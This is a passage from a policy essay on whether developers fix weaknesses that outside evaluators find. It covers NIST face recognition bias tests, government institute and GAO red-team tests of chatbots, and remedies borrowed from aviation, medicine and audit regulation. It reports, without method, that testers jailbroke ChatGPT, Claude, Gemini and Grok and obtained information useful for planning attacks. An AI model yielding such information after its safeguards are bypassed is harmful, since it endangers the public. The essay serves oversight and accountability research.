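NIST has tested face recognition for many years, and companies keep sending it new algorithms. Its 2019 report on demographic differences found much larger gaps between groups in false positives, where software matches photographs of two different people, than in false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the 2022 follow-up found that bias had fallen as developers worked on it, although the size of the improvement was hard to measure. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a running table of both kinds of error by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025.

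Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports similar progress in software that estimates age from a face. In NIST's May 2026 results, the newest algorithms had smaller average errors and smaller gaps between groups.

In slides on the recognition tests, Grother plots how often one company's algorithms wrongly rejected a match, for versions delivered to NIST between 2017 and 2026, and describes "broad durable gains". This is better evidence of lasting improvement than a single retest, because an outside body measured successive versions over nine years. But it's poor evidence that the testing caused the improvement, since image recognition improved generally in that time and companies wanted to sell more accurate software whether or not NIST tested it.

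Long-running tests also need new data, since developers may fit their software to the old photographs. NIST suspended its face and iris tests in 2025 to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). New data makes the next results more trustworthy but harder to compare with earlier ones, unless the testers run some algorithms on both the old and new data.

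Improving an algorithm doesn't help people who still use the old version, and Grother's slides list the use of legacy algorithms as a risk. Some failures also have little to do with the algorithm. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States were tied to mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). In one case, police held a woman who was eight months pregnant for 11 hours over a carjacking. Video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant, but retesting the software would not have made the officers look at it.

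### How developers of language models have responded

In November 2024, the American and British government institutes published their first joint test of a model, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When testers used jailbreaks, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented". In FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, Anthropic said it was pleased with the partnership and looked forward to more of it. The statement mentions no repair, so it wouldn't count as a response by the Belfer definition.

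OpenAI gave outsiders a more useful reply in September 2025. It said that CAISI, the American institute, had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

Verifying a repair takes more cooperation. In April 2026, the British institute AISI, which had already found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, couldn't properly test their final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

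The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published a report on the same day as the Belfer study. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and within 12 hours got past each product's safeguards and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four companies replied in writing that they had been strengthening their safeguards.

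OpenAI went furthest. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), it reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. OpenAI made this second measurement alone, and the test was easy to pass because it reused requests written for the old model.

The GAO had good security reasons for withholding its methods and not saying which product gave which results, but this means nobody outside can repeat the test or match a company's reply to a particular failure. Even the GAO couldn't always tell whether a company had responded. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the investigators didn't know whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

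### Why companies may not respond

Companies have no general duty to answer an outside evaluator. Their own safety frameworks could fill this gap, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores them on 65 criteria, drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that they fall short. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI's procedures did not link crossing a danger threshold to any decision about release. But the lack of a duty can't fully explain why some evaluations lead to no changes, since Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had no legal duty to reply to Buolamwini and Gebru, and all three changed their products.

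Those companies had a commercial reason to act, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. But a chatbot with stricter safeguards may turn away legitimate customers, and retraining it can delay a release while competitors carry on. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so readers may want to discount its grades, but they can check the wording of the pledges themselves.

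Companies can resist vague findings more easily. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to make sure results are informative about a model outside the settings tested. OpenAI complained that the GAO hadn't clearly separated what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added, and Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary web search. The GAO conceded to Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. These reasonable objections also give a company grounds for doing nothing. A specific finding, such as an error rate for darker-skinned women, is much harder to dispute and gives engineers a place to start.

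Timing and access also affect whether a report leads to changes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. If they find a fault the day before release, the company has to either delay the release or go ahead with a known weakness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that developers largely control what evaluators assess and how the results are interpreted, so a company can have a finding classed as minor before anyone discusses a repair.

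Finally, a company may repair a weakness and keep quiet about it. An announcement could help attackers who target customers still on the old version, and a lawyer might read it as an admission of fault. This is the only one of these explanations in which the weakness is gone, but outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from inaction without retesting the system.

Commercial pressure seems to me the most likely reason companies leave a serious, clearly described weakness unfixed, since it would still apply if evaluators had better access and wrote better reports. Researchers could use the Belfer data to test whether vagueness and timing matter. If they do, companies should have responded more often to findings with precise failure rates and to findings they received before release.

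### Remedies and the practice of older industries

In software security, a researcher who finds a fault has long been expected to report it privately, give the company a fixed period to respond, and then publish it with any reply or repair. Buolamwini and Gebru followed much the same procedure, and when Buolamwini presented the study she included IBM's updated results. The procedure works without a law, but it requires the researcher to be free to publish, which an evaluator under contract may not be.

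The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. American practice in three of these fields shows what such mechanisms can look like:

| Field | Deadline | What the public sees | Who checks the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The transport secretary must answer a safety recommendation from accident investigators within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal | Each recommendation and its current status | The investigators, who judge whether the action taken is acceptable |
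| Medicines | The FDA usually asks a manufacturer to answer a warning letter within 15 working days | The warning letter, and a close-out letter if the FDA issues one | The FDA, usually through another inspection |
| Audit firms | A firm has 12 months to correct faults in its quality control | Those faults, if the firm fails to correct them | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |
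| Frontier AI | No general deadline for answering an outside evaluator | Whatever the developer and evaluator publish | Often nobody outside the company |

The accident investigators can't force anyone to accept their recommendations. The secretary only has to reply and give reasons, which takes little work, and AI developers could do the same. The 179 significant-risk findings in the Belfer study cover three and a half years, or about one a week for the entire industry. Replying to every complaint from anybody would take much more work, so a rule requiring replies would need a similar threshold for significance.

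Publishing a status for each finding would take little extra work. The status could show whether the company accepts the finding, disputes it, has fixed it or has decided to leave it unfixed, and in which version, much like the table the weld plant filled in after its retest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators and developers could publish unresolved disagreements beside the findings, so a dispute needn't delay publication of the rest. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want companies to report test results from both before and after they add safety measures. With only the later results, a reader can't tell how much of a good result depends on a filter that somebody might bypass.

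The PCAOB, which regulates US auditors, keeps its criticism of an audit firm's quality control private if the firm corrects the problem in time. This gives the firm a reason to make the repair and let an outsider confirm it. Under a similar rule, a finding about an AI system could stay private if the developer repaired the weakness within a set period and let an evaluator verify the repair. Otherwise, the finding would be published. The public would learn that a repair had been made without learning how to exploit the original fault. This wouldn't suit faults that endanger users in the meantime, because those users need a warning straight away.

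Brundage and colleagues also use the PCAOB as a model, but for a proposed auditor of auditors, which wouldn't require developers to fix anything. Two of their other proposals relate more directly to commercial pressure. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy and ask developers for explicit insurance against AI-related risks. An insurer that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to ask which findings remain unresolved.

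Independent retesting is the most expensive of these remedies and the only one that can verify a repair. Requiring a retest for every finding would probably use up evaluators' time on minor faults. Requiring one for the most severe findings and a random sample of the rest would make more sense, because any developer who reports a repair would know that someone might check it.
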